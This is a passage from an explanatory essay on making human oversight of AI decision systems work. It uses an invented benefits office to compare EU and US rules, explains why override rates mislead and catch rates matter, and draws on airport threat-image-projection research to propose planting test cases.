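**Naming who is responsible** gives those people a reason to maintain the other safeguards. Singapore's framework recommends that organisations divide duties among their own managers, technical staff and users, and specify in contracts what developers and suppliers must do. In the benefits office, one manager might be responsible for the agent's permissions and another for the quality of its decisions. The software company would have to report any change to the model. Making a single caseworker responsible for everything would be simpler, but she could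 not change the permissions or see the company's updates.

An organisation should usually set permission limits first, because the other safeguards depend on people paying attention or acting after the event. The Pentagon's directive applies the same idea by requiring a weapon to stay within the time and area its commander intended.

### Two designs for the benefits office

Suppose the benefits office is in the EU, and the rules for high-risk systems have taken effect after the Omnibus delay. The software company would have to build tools for supervising the system into the product. A sensible screen would warn caseworkers about types of claims the system handles badly. Caseworkers would also need to be able to override any recommendation and stop the system. Article 14 does not require a caseworker to read every file, but EU data protection law restricts decisions made by machines alone,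 so the safest design legally is to involve a caseworker before each decision is made.

An American federal agency with the same system would start from M-25-21, which presumes that AI used to decide benefit claims is high-impact. The agency could also have a caseworker review each decision before it is issued. Or it could let the system issue decisions and assign most of its staff to monitoring and appeals, if it could defend that arrangement as "suitable" oversight.

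The designs would produce different errors. In the earlier example, the system is wrong on 8% of 10,000 claims a month, and caseworkers who read every file cut the 800 errors to 400. Suppose instead that the system decides alone, half of its errors are wrongful refusals, and a quarter of the people wrongly refused appeal successfully. Appeals would correct 100 errors and leave 700, including all 400 wrongful approvals.

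The appeals design needs fewer staff and gives most people a correct answer sooner. But it relies on claimants to find the mistakes, and those in the most difficulty may be least able to appeal.

Weak supervision could reverse the result. If caseworkers corrected only 30% of the system's errors and wrongly rejected 5% of its correct recommendations, the office would issue 1,020 wrong decisions before any appeals. An office cannot determine from either legal text which of these situations it is in.

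The regimes also differ in who can ask for changes. In the EU, the provider must plan for supervision before selling the system, while an American agency has to secure what it needs through its contract. The Federation of American Scientists found that agencies and suppliers had trouble deciding when in the purchasing process to assess a system's risks. An agency that assesses the risks after signing the contract may learn too late that caseworkers cannot see the original documents.

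An American agency can also argue that its use of an AI system is not high-impact because caseworkers, not the system, provide the principal basis for decisions. An official must document that conclusion, which would be hard to believe if the office's logs showed that staff accepted almost every recommendation within seconds.

### Responsibility, correction and speed

The two main reasons to require human supervision are that a person can take responsibility for a decision, which software cannot do, and may correct a mistake before it harms anyone. JSP 936 relies on the first reason when it describes people as "unique moral agents" who remain accountable for how defence uses AI. A rule can make a person responsible without leading to any corrections, for example when an official signs every refusal without reading it.

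People also make terrible mistakes without machines. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues for human judgment over autonomous weapons, beginning with his platoon's 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan. Human error is a reason to test people and machines together, but it does not show that a machine alone would do better.

The main practical objection is that people are too slow, or too few, to supervise what machines can do. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes a revised American targeting doctrine. The doctrine anticipates systems in which AI starts actions and people monitor them, and warns that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's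 AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both statements could be true, because the official was describing current practice rather than the future systems the doctrine anticipates.

Speed is a good reason to skip approval in a few cases. M-25-21 gives the example of an automatic safety mechanism that must act at once to prevent harm. Waiting for approval would defeat the mechanism's purpose, but the agency must still decide who oversees it and who answers for it. The exemption for missile defences in Directive 3000.09 follows similar reasoning.

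That reasoning does not apply to most government work. A benefits claim can wait a day for a second look, though it should not wait a month. The office's problem is the volume of claims, which it can handle by hiring staff or by sorting claims according to the harm a mistake would do. It might check every proposed refusal but only a sample of approvals, because a person wrongly refused benefits can lose their home, whereas a wrongful approval mainly wastes money.

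When operators have only seconds to act, requiring them to supervise each action may just shift the blame to the person least able to prevent a mistake. In the Patriot shooting, the more important decision came before the aircraft appeared, when somebody chose to run the system in automatic mode. Rules for fast systems should therefore name the person who chooses the mode and its limits, and require that person to know how often the system mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile.

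## Checking whether human supervision works

Lawmakers who require a person to supervise an AI system assume that the person can do it. Green (2021) examined this assumption in 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some policies restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and others require human input to be "meaningful".

An office can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone press "confirm". Giving officials discretion helps only if they can tell good recommendations from bad ones. Green cites research, including work on automation bias, in which people accepted wrong advice and rejected correct advice. Policies that require "meaningful" input are more ambitious, but they still assume that people will catch errors under the right conditions, and they don't require agencies to show that people do.

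Green concludes that oversight policies can do harm. Promising human review makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed system. When the system makes a mistake, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved the decision. In the invented benefits office, a minister could justify buying an inaccurate system by pointing to the caseworkers' review, then blame a caseworker who had two minutes for each file.

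### Proving that oversight works first

Green wants governments to rely less on individual supervisors and more on institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and give empirical evidence that the planned supervision works. The public would then review this case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Afterwards, the agency would track how often staff overrode the algorithm.

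Green himself cites some evidence that supervision can work. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by an algorithm that scored reports of possible abuse or neglect. This weakens any general claim that people cannot supervise algorithms, but it supports the proposal by suggesting that some agencies could pass the test.

An agency cannot get good evidence about supervision until its staff use the system, but a limited pilot would largely solve this problem. In *Beyond Model Readiness*, Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026), who work at a research centre in the Philippine education department, propose making deployment decisions in stages. Their framework is for assessing whether an institution is ready to use a particular system, and the result can be "no", "pilot only" or "ready for broader deployment". It covers operations, data, human oversight,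 long-term funding and legal requirements.

The framework comes from two projects in a large public school system. One estimated young children's body measurements from photographs, so that staff could refer children who might need help. The team began developing a model within two months, but expanding data collection to more schools took over six months longer because each site had to agree. Wider use also depended on schools having qualified people to refer the children to.

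The other project analysed recordings of children reading aloud to identify early learning problems. Before any wider rollout, internal reviewers required limits on who could see a child's risk score, a comparison with existing screening, and a formal route for referrals. They also wanted safeguards against stigmatising labels. Both projects remained at or near the pilot stage, mainly for institutional reasons.

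Legara and colleagues propose checking whether human oversight has qualified reviewers, clear authority to override, referral routes and stable staffing. Without these, they warn, human review "becomes nominal". They acknowledge that two cases do not validate the framework as a measuring instrument, and they do not report how many errors reviewers caught. An office could therefore meet all their conditions and still supervise badly. The checks are most useful for ruling out arrangements that cannot work before spending money on testing the rest.

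Another objection is that demanding proof can delay a system that would help people. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, argue that a government also fails the public if it declines to use a system that would materially improve outcomes. They don't accept that having a person formally present is enough for accountability, so they are not defending the policies Green criticises. But their argument suggests that a fair standard of proof would require the benefits office to show that caseworkers do better with the system than they did without it, not that they catch every error. Full public review also seems excessive for minor tools, such as one that sorts an office's incoming mail.

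### What NIST found about human factors

NIST's 2026 study of monitoring gives agencies little help in producing this proof. Rao and colleagues call the interaction between people and AI systems "understudied" and list five gaps:

- research on how people and AI systems influence each other over time
- ways to tell what users intend, or how they perceive the system
- knowledge of how users behave, including how their habits change
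- information about who the users are, such as whether they are doctors or children
- use of the data that software already collects about how people use it

They also describe the effort of collecting feedback as a barrier. A workshop participant expected users to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy, so an office that relied on such surveys would hear mostly from unhappy users.

Rao and colleagues suggest that the area may be "relatively underexplored", partly because it had a wider range of challenges than other kinds of monitoring. But they list six challenges for human factors and five for checking whether a system still works as intended, so the difference is small. More important for a government, none of the six is about whether reviewers catch a system's errors. The point about unused data is still helpful, since the benefits office's software may already record whether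 a caseworker opened the scanned payslip before confirming.

### Why the override rate is a poor measure

The earlier comparison of three groups of caseworkers showed that the same override rate can accompany very different results, even when the systems are equally accurate. The rate is even less informative when the systems' accuracy differs. Suppose two offices each handle 10,000 claims a month and override 3% of recommendations. Neither office overrides any correct recommendations.

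| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 300 (3%) | 1,000 (10%) |
| Errors caught | 300 (all) | 300 (30%) |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Decisions still wrong | 0 | 700 (7%) |

An office's override rate might also stay the same over a year if an update made the system less accurate while caseworkers became less careful. A falling rate could mean that the system has improved or that staff have stopped checking its recommendations. Setting a target for the rate would make it even less informative, since caseworkers could meet the target by rejecting recommendations at random.

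The office needs to know the catch rate, the share of the machine's errors that reviewers correct. It could estimate this from the claims it decides again each month, if its logs include the original recommendations. But an accurate system produces few errors to study. If the system is wrong 3% of the time, a sample of 680 claims will contain about 20 errors. If caseworkers caught 10 of these, the 95% interval for their catch rate would run from 30% to 70%.

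### Planting cases with known answers

The office can get more errors to study by adding test cases to the ordinary queue. It could take old claims on which two experienced caseworkers agree, change the identifying details, and attach a wrong recommendation to each. Mistakes the system has made before are best, because invented ones may be easier to spot. The software must stop each test case before it leads to a payment or a letter.

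If reviewers catch 20 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 40%, with a 95% interval of about 28% to 54%. This is enough to rule out a claim that reviewers catch nearly everything. It may not show whether they improve on the machine, because the break-even catch rate in the earlier example of team accuracy was 45%, which lies inside the interval. Narrowing the margin to about 7 points either way would take roughly 190 planted errors.

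As in the experiments on reliance, the office should also plant cases with correct recommendations, so that nobody gets a perfect score by rejecting everything.

The test would take about 38 hours even if caseworkers spent 45 minutes on each of the 50 cases, compared with 510 hours for deciding 680 claims again. It cannot replace that larger check, because planted cases do not show how often the system is wrong on real claims.

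### The airport precedent

Airports have used planted tests for years. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat, and the system immediately shows whether the software added the item. Airports typically do this for 1% to 4% of bags.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with those of about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who detected more planted images also did better in the covert tests. A score one standard deviation higher on the planted images went with nearly 50% higher odds of finding the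 real item, which would raise an average screener's chance from 79% to about 85%.

Planted tests therefore give some information about real performance, but they overstate it. Screeners found a larger share of the planted items than of the real ones, possibly because some projected images look artificial. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners judged about a third of the projected images at one airport unrealistic.

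The airport also needed many images to compare individual screeners. Reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people and not chance. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

On average, a screener had to see 125 planted images for a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 enough for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8 if the result has consequences for the person tested. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, had recommended pooling data and using a large, representative library of images.

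A benefits office could not collect that much data on individuals. If 50 caseworkers shared 50 planted errors a month, each would need almost 18 years to see 214. The airport's figures may not apply exactly to benefit claims, but the office should use its own results to judge the whole arrangement, not to rank staff.

Planted tests can also become less reliable over time. Over the four years, the average score on planted images rose and screeners' scores became more alike, so the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images. They advise airports to replace easy images when the average score approaches 90%. A benefits office should likewise stop using cases that its staff have started to recognise.

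The airport data did not include false alarms on harmless bags. Some checked-baggage systems can measure these because they show pictures of whole bags, with or without a threat. A benefits office can do the same by planting complete claims.

Planting errors may also change how people behave. People are more likely to miss things that are rare, so seeing more threats can keep screeners alert. This is one reason airports use the method. But screeners who only ever see projected threats may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that no fictional item is present. Buser and colleagues therefore want airports to keep running covert tests. The equivalent for the benefits office would be a complete fictional application submitted from outside, which would also test how staff handle documents before the AI system processes them.

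### What an inspector would need

A catch rate shows how well supervision works, but an inspector needs other records to explain why. If the rate is low, the inspector could ask the office for the following.

| Record | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Review times by type of claim | Files confirmed too quickly for anyone to have read them | A file may stay open while nobody is at the desk |
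| Workload and staffing | Too few hours for the reading that the rules assume | A monthly average can hide a rush before a deadline |
| Authority to refuse a recommendation | Overrides that need a manager's permission or extra paperwork | The written rules may differ from what managers expect |
| Outcomes of appeals | Wrongful refusals that caseworkers confirmed | Some claimants never appeal, and nobody appeals a wrongful approval |

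Workload is a good first check because simple arithmetic can show that proper supervision is impossible. If an office receives 10,000 claims a month and each file takes 12 minutes to read, reading them all takes 2,000 hours. Eight reviewers with 150 hours each per month can read only 60% of the files. Green told the Financial Times in 2025 that human overseers have tight schedules and many cases to review, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

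Long stretches of review can also reduce attention. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, describes a study of airport screeners in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when workload was high. The drop was 2% at first but grew faster as the shift went on. The EU limits screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray inspection at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over time. Reviewing benefit claims is a different task, so the office should not copy the 20-minute limit. Once it has planted enough cases, it could compare catch rates early and late in the day.

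To check whether caseworkers have the authority to override the system, an inspector should interview them without their managers and look at what happened after past overrides. If confirming a recommendation takes one click but overriding it requires a written justification, staff with a daily target have a reason to confirm. The office should also record whether each refusal followed the system's recommendation, so that an inspector can see whether claimants win appeals more often when the caseworker agreed with the system.

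Staff also need protection from misuse of these records. The EU requires extra training for screeners whose scores on planted images fall below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise staff based on their scores. A benefits office that punished caseworkers based on a few planted errors would mostly be punishing them for bad luck. If a caseworker caught two of five, the 95% interval for her catch rate would run from about 12% to 77%. Staff who feared punishment might also warn one another about planted cases, which would ruin the test.

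The office should tell staff in advance that it plants cases, as the airport did, and agree with them how it will use the results. It could give caseworkers immediate private feedback while sending managers and inspectors figures for whole teams. It should protect review times in the same way, because a manager could use them to demand faster work. If the team's catch rate is low, the office should look at workload, the design of the screen and the system's accuracy before blaming anyone.
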